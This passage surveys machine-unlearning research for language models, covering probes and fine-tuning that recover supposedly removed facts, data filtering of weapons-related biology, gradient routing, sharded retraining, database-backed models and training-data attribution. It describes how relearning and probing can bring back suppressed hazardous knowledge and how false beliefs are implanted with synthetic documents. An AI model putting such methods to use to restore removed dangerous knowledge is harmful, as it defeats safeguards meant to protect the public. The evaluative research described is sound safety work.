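Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that unlearning often leaves information in a model's hidden states, the activation vectors that pass between layers. If moving the last of these vectors in some direction v raises every token's score by the same amount, softmax cancels the change, so information stored along v would not affect the output probabilities.

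Their theorem puts limits on the two quantities. Let S be the sensitive content and R the last hidden vector. μ is the average position of R along v for each value of S, and τ² is the variance of everything else that moves R in that direction. The information in the hidden vector is then at least

I(S; R) ≥ ½ × log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

where N measures how widely μ is spread. If Z is the next token, C is the text so far, and ε is the most by which a unit step along v can change any score beyond a shift common to all of them, the information in the output is at most

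I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × variance of μ

Suppose μ has a normal distribution with variance 9, so N is also 9, and suppose τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01. The hidden vector then carries at least 1.15 units of information about the sensitive content, while the output adds at most 0.0009 units to what the text so far already reveals. An unlearning method could produce this result by changing only the matrix that turns the hidden vector into token scores, leaving the earlier layers intact.

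The theorem applies less directly to language models than this suggests. It treats τ² as random noise independent of the text, but a language model computes the hidden vector from the text, so the same text always gives the same vector. For a fact with a limited number of possible answers, such as a year, N is also zero, so the first bound guarantees nothing. The basic point doesn't depend on the theorem, because an output layer can ignore information that the previous layers still supply. Only experiments can show whether this happens in unlearned models.

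Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe for each layer of several unlearned models. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's output matrix and writes answers instead of choosing between labels. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the questions targeted for unlearning and tested them on the rest. When asked for a year mentioned in a news story, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes on their layer 28 gave the right year, 2005. Across sets of invented biographies, news articles and questions about dangerous biology, probes often recovered more than the models' own answers did. This was also true of RMU models, which had done well in other researchers' tests with linear probes.

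Training such a probe resembles a relearning test in which only the last step of the computation can change. For a model with 7 billion weights, the probe has about 131 million weights. In one of the news tests, it was trained on 80 questions and tested on only 20 new ones. The probe could have learned what kind of answer to expect. The researchers did not train the same probes on a model that had never seen the material, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from what the unlearned models still contained.

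The study's relearning test has the problem that Deeb and Roger's split was meant to avoid. It retrained models on part of the removed material and then tested them on the whole of it. On the news articles, scores for reproducing the text were:

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 56.3 | – |
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
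| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

After retraining, two of the models reproduced the articles better than the original model had, so the retraining must have taught them some of the text. It may also have raised the scores for the other methods in the same way.

SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. PARS, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, trains probes to extract the removed material from several layers while training the model to make those probes fail. After retraining, PARS's score on the articles was 35 per cent lower than SAM's. The paper gives the reduction as 61 per cent, which its table does not support. On the invented authors, PARS and NPO had the same score after retraining. Since PARS trains against probes, the relearning results are better evidence of its success than further tests with similar probes would be.

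### Removing a fact where the model looks it up

If unlearning often leaves a fact stored and blocks it at a later step, changing the layers that look the fact up might work better. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues on which sports athletes play, retraining recovered much less of the unlearned knowledge after edits to the lookup layers than after edits to the parts of the model identified by causal tracing.

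Guo and colleagues found a similar difference using probes. They trained the probes on athletes whose sports they had not changed, then applied them to athletes whose sports they had. In models edited at the traced locations, the probes found the original sport almost every time in some early layers, although the models now gave a different sport. In models edited at the lookup layers, the original sport was much harder to find, and the new one appeared in earlier layers.

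They also found that both causal tracing and training the whole model changed a larger share of the parts that extract an answer than of the parts that look it up. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that gradient difference reduced support for the removed facts only in the last layers, while SSIUU reduced it in many parts of the network. SSIUU and PARS both use internal measurements to guide unlearning, but a program makes the measurements and nobody has to identify where a fact is stored.

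The evidence for targeting lookup layers is still narrow because the relearning comparison covers only one kind of fact, with three possible answers. The LACUNA experiment gives clearer evidence for targeting the right weights, but only because its researchers had chosen those weights in advance.

### What a tester needs

Checking the result requires less knowledge of the network than aiming the removal does:

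| Check | Access needed | Does anyone have to interpret the internals? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Queries | No | Knowledge that another wording or another attempt would bring out |
| Probe | Activations | Yes | Knowledge in the weights that the input does not bring into the activations |
| Relearning test | Weights or a fine-tuning interface | No | Knowledge hidden separately for each fact |

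A tester can run the relearning test without seeing the model's weights, by uploading some of the removed facts to a commercial fine-tuning service and then asking the model about the others. The results are therefore evidence against relying on questions alone, but they don't show that testers must inspect a model's internals to discover that unlearning has failed.

Anyone who could run this test could also bring the information back. If a developer publishes a model's weights or sells fine-tuning, addresses that are only hidden remain a risk. If outsiders can only send queries, suppression may be enough, and Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not always require complete removal. They still prefer to aim for removal, partly because nobody can try every prompt that might get around suppression.

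Comparing a model with one that never saw the data requires the original training data and the money for another training run, so access to a fine-tuning service is not enough. Mandal and Gottwald left their largest image model out of this comparison because of the cost. An outside auditor of a commercial language model would depend on the developer to provide the second model.

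## Controlling what a system learns in the first place

If unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as though it had never seen certain data, a developer could also train such a model from the start. The training process is then a third place to intervene, besides a network's internals and its inputs and outputs, because a developer can control which texts the network learns from and which weights those texts change. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* for intervening during training because an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

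### Retraining only part of a system

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), a method that reduces the computation needed to retrain without a deleted record. The developer divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each, with no information shared between the models during training. The finished system runs each input through every model and returns the majority answer.

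Suppose a hospital splits its patient records into ten equal shards and trains a separate model on each. Each record then influences only one model. If a patient withdraws a record, the hospital retrains that model without it, which takes at most a tenth of the work of retraining all ten.

Dividing shards into slices can reduce the retraining further. The hospital divides each shard into ten slices, trains on one slice, then on two, and so on up to ten, and saves the weights before adding each slice. If every stage makes the same number of passes through its data, the ten stages together process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 slices. A record in the last slice affects only the final stage, so to remove it the hospital repeats 10/55 of one model's training, or 1.8 per cent of the ensemble's. To remove a record in the first slice, it must still repeat all of that model's training, a tenth of the ensemble's.

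The result is exact unlearning, because the deleted record has no influence on any of the final models. But the savings shrink as requests accumulate. If the hospital handles k requests together and they fall at random among the shards, the average number of models to retrain is

10 × (1 − 0.9^k)

This gives 6.5 models for ten requests and 9.6 for thirty. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards.

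Each model also learns from less data, which can make it less accurate. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests and lost 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced the loss on complex tasks to about two points, but retraining a shard does not remove anything the starting model had learned.

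This method works poorly for language models. Each of ten models would have to learn grammar and general knowledge from a tenth of the text, and the system would have to run all ten to produce each token. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a design that gives each subject its own module without a shared core. Modules for subjects with little text performed badly because each had to learn basic language from that text alone.

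Unlike patient records, facts also recur across web pages. If 20 pages scattered at random gave the dose of gentamicin as 17, deleting them all would mean retraining an average of 8.8 of the ten models. If a fact appeared on only one page, deleting it would mean retraining only one model, but the other nine would never have been trained on the fact and could outvote the one that had. Recent work still applies SISA mainly where the data divide more neatly. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to remove whole classes of images from image classifiers.

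### Filtering the training data

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can remove the relevant text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without.

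The full filter has two stages. A program first searches for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the total. A small language model then checks the rest and selects which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more blocklist terms.

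The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. When the models had to score each answer separately, without seeing the other options, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched the unfiltered model on tests of general ability. The format mattered because someone who always picked the longest option would have got 46 per cent of the original multiple-choice questions right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

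The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about it, over ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not very many. Someone who could run that many could cheaply run a few thousand more, though suitable training text might be hard to get.

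The filtered models could still use information in the prompt that they had not learned in training. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

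O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the filtered subject, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to dislodge than ignorance. This had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect that their documents failed to implant coherent beliefs partly because a language model had rewritten each one separately. Slocum and colleagues had successfully implanted false claims using documents that all described one consistent world.

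Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses short harmful passages in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it without removing biology, in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. In the more effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. A model trained with document filtering did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

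To compare filtering with unlearning, they also fine-tuned the models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as an unfiltered model did. A model unlearned with RMU needed a thirteenth as much text as one trained with token replacement, but two thirds as much as one trained with document filtering. The second gap is far smaller than the *Deep Ignorance* results suggest. The two studies used different subjects, models and measures, so the size of filtering's advantage may depend heavily on the case.

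Rathi and Radford built their token filter with help from interpretability tools, using one model's internals to control what another would learn. To get examples of medical tokens, they took about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder for Google's model Gemma 2 9B and marked the tokens that strongly activated them. They then used those labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run.

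Filtering is a poor way to keep a model from learning the wrong dose of gentamicin. A filter can detect that a page is about antibiotics much more easily than it can detect that 17 should be 1.7, and removing every page about the drug would also keep the model from learning the right dose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of the documents, and less well for general tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers.

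### Choosing where knowledge goes

Filters miss some documents, and the model learns as much from those as from any others. Gradient routing reduces this problem. The developer trains the model on the unwanted material but directs what it learns into a small set of weights chosen in advance, then sets those weights to zero. Boglioni and colleagues had confined invented facts to chosen weights to test unlearning methods, and gradient routing uses the same idea to make real knowledge removable.

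Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It treats the training text in three ways:

- **Text labelled as the unwanted subject.** The program calculates all the gradients as usual but updates only the designated weights.
- **Text labelled as safe.** The program sets the designated weights to zero while the model processes the text, so that the model learns to do without them.
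- **Unlabelled text.** Training proceeds normally, and any weight can change.

The third group is where mistakes matter. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they set the reserved weights to zero, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. Less than 1 per cent of what the unlabelled text could have taught had leaked into the other weights. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

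The likely reason is that the labelled Spanish text trains the designated weights to handle Spanish. The model then already relies on those weights when it processes unlabelled Spanish text, so the gradients change them most. Researchers call this absorption. Gradient measurements mostly fit this explanation, though the other weights also received sizeable updates from Spanish text.

In a more realistic test, the researchers tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled the articles by topic, so plenty of biology remained in articles labelled as other topics. The masked model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, including one whose filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking made training on other subjects 5 to 6 per cent less efficient.

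The researchers then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything:

| How the model lost its biology | Tokens of biology needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model was also slightly worse at general text, which may have slowed its recovery a little. The study measured only how well the models predicted text, and the models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities.

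Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each feed-forward layer, one for each restricted subject. If E₁ is the shared core and E₂ to E_N are the modules, the layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A developer could run one model with the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module and updates the core only some of the time.

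With complete labels, GRAM removed subjects about as well as training a separate filtered model for each combination, and used a fifth of the training compute in a five-way comparison. When the researchers labelled only half of the text, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 against 0.85, where lower is better. The score is the fraction of its training an ordinary model would need to predict the restricted text as well as the model being tested.

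Even 0.60 is far from complete ignorance on this scale. Part of that figure probably reflects general language ability, which helps a model predict text on any subject. Filtered models also fell further behind on the removed subjects as they grew. Roland and colleagues do not know how later training on conversations would affect the separation between modules. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the method, describes the results as preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

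If a developer chooses before training where a model will store a subject, nobody has to find the location afterward. But the method works on subjects that a classifier can label. A developer could give a module to a whole field such as virology much more easily than to a single fact such as the dose of gentamicin, and would have to suspect before training that the dose might need correcting.

### Keeping facts outside the weights

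MYCIN's builders could correct a dose because they stored its knowledge separately from the program that reasoned with it. Developers can partly restore this separation by giving a language model a store of facts to consult. In the simplest method, called retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. The hospital could keep its dosing table in such a collection and correct an entry in seconds.

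Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the old figure of 17 may return whenever the search fails or the model doesn't use the result. A limited-memory language model is designed to keep facts out of the weights from the start. The developer annotates the training text so that the model learns to query a database when it needs a fact. The training loss excludes the retrieved values, so gradient descent does little to store them in the weights.

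Deleting a fact then means deleting a database entry. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, by removing the entries for 5 per cent of the data. A statistical test found no significant difference between the resulting model and one that had never had those facts, though this does not prove that there was none. The model's other abilities did not suffer. To make such deletion possible, the developer first has to annotate the text and train a new model on it.

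*Co-LMLM* (2026) tested whether facts had moved out of the weights by blocking a later model of this type from using its database. The share of the model's factual statements that were correct dropped substantially, so the database was supplying many of the facts. If that share stayed above zero, some facts may still have been in the weights.

A model can also give a fact after its database entry has been deleted. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) distinguishes three ways this might happen. The weights may contain the fact, another entry may supply it, or the search may return a similar entry that happens to lead to the right answer. To tell these apart, Raeesi and Roed tested the same model with the full database, with the entry deleted, and with retrieval switched off after the deletion, and compared its answers.

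Across 12,228 deletions, the amount that survived ranged from 0.7 per cent with the model's original database to 13.6 per cent with the most difficult of the databases the researchers built to defeat deletion. The wording of the question had no independent effect on the amount that survived. Raeesi and Roed conclude that how well such a model forgets depends mainly on whoever manages the database. For example, a hospital that stored gentamicin's dose under both its generic name and a brand name would have to find both entries to delete it.

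The weights still have to contain grammar, arithmetic and any general knowledge the annotations did not cover. The model might look up 1.7 correctly and then multiply it wrongly by the patient's weight, and editing an entry would not correct that error. A structure designed for human control also does not guarantee that the control works. Basu and colleagues switched off named hazard concepts in Steerling-8B and did no better than when they switched off random ones.

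### Tracing an error to its source

If a developer wants to delete the page that taught a model the wrong dose, someone first has to find it. Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a particular document had been missing from its training. The direct method is to retrain without the document and compare. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a model trained on n documents, the estimated change in the weights from removing document z is

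(1/n) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z)

H measures how the gradient of the average loss changes as each weight changes. Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of an answer's score estimates the effect on that answer.

For example, suppose a model with one weight learns the average dose from ten pages, nine of which give 1.7 and one of which gives 17. The weight settles at 3.23. If the loss on each page is half the squared difference between the weight and the page's figure, H is 1 and the gradient for the faulty page is 3.23 − 17 = −13.77. The formula predicts that removing the page would change the weight by −1.38, to 1.85. Retraining without the page would give 1.7, so the predicted change has the right direction and 90 per cent of the right size.

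For a language model, H would need a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main ways they judge the resulting estimates. One is to retrain models on random parts of the data and check whether attribution predicted their outputs. The other is to check whether attribution ranks documents known to state a fact above the rest. For the second test, the study uses invented facts, so that the model could have learned them only from the documents containing them.

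Training data attribution methods are not yet reliable enough for a developer to trust a single method's ranking of which examples influenced a model. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on choosing training data, finding toxic or biased examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, simpler techniques sometimes had advantages, and the results depended on the setup of each test. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports a claim about the data's influence, even if other methods do not.

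The page that states an error may also not be the one that most influenced the model to make it. Rathi and Radford note that some documents improve a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of it. For the gentamicin dose, a developer might do best to run an ordinary text search for pages that mention the drug and the figure 17, then use attribution to decide which to examine first.

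### What helps once a model is trained

SISA, filtering and limited-memory training require decisions before training starts, and so do the versions of gradient routing that remove what a model learns in its original training. A developer who has already trained a model without these methods would have to train another to use them.

Gradient routing can still control what an existing model learns next. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) freezes a trained model's weights, which keep whatever they already held, and directs unwanted behaviour from further training into added parts that can be removed. It used models with up to 8 billion weights for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, and up to 32 billion for ordinary fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues also cite Redirection for Erasing Memory, a method that moves unwanted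 knowledge from a trained model into newly added neurons, which the developer can then delete.

Anyone who has a finished model's weights and training data can use attribution on it, but attribution only identifies documents. Deleting a faulty page from the training data improves the next model but doesn't change the current one.

Retrieval is the most useful of these methods for the hospital because it works with an existing model and needs no access to the weights. Search results could largely override even the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted, so a dosing table in the prompt has a good chance of overriding the model's answer of 17. However, retrieval would not protect a patient whose address is already in the weights.
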